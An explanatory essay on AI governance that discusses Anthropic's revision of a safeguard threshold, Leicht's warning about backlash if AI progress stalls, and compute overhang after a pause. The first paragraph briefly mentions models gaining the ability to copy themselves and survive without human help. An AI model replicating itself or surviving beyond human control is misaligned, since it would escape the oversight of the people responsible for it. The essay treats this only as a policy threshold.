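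One rule in Anthropic's policy came too early. In 2023 the company decided to require stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, it concluded that this level of ability didn't require them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further investigation. A company can correct such a mistake by revising its policy, but changing a law usually takes longer.

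In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) worries about a backlash if AI progress stalls after officials have heard urgent warnings. Progress might stall because investors lose patience or because researchers need a new technical approach. Policymakers could then conclude that the warnings were false, distrust the people who made them and face more pressure from industry to remove existing rules.

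Risk could keep building during the pause, because computing power would become cheaper and more businesses would come to depend on AI. When progress resumed, developers could use the accumulated resources all at once. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, but after a long pause it might happen in a single step. Governments would have less time to respond and less political support for doing so.

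Epoch AI's index shows that general progress has not stalled since Leicht wrote in August 2024, but his argument also applies to individual abilities. A warning about a breakthrough task can look like a false alarm until shortly before it comes true.

Leicht advises policymakers to acknowledge that progress may stall, and to give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow AI closely instead of relying on fixed rules. That preparation would be useful whether progress is fast or slow, but it needs continual investment because a test can be too easy for new models as soon as it is ready, as happened with AISI's hardest simulated network.
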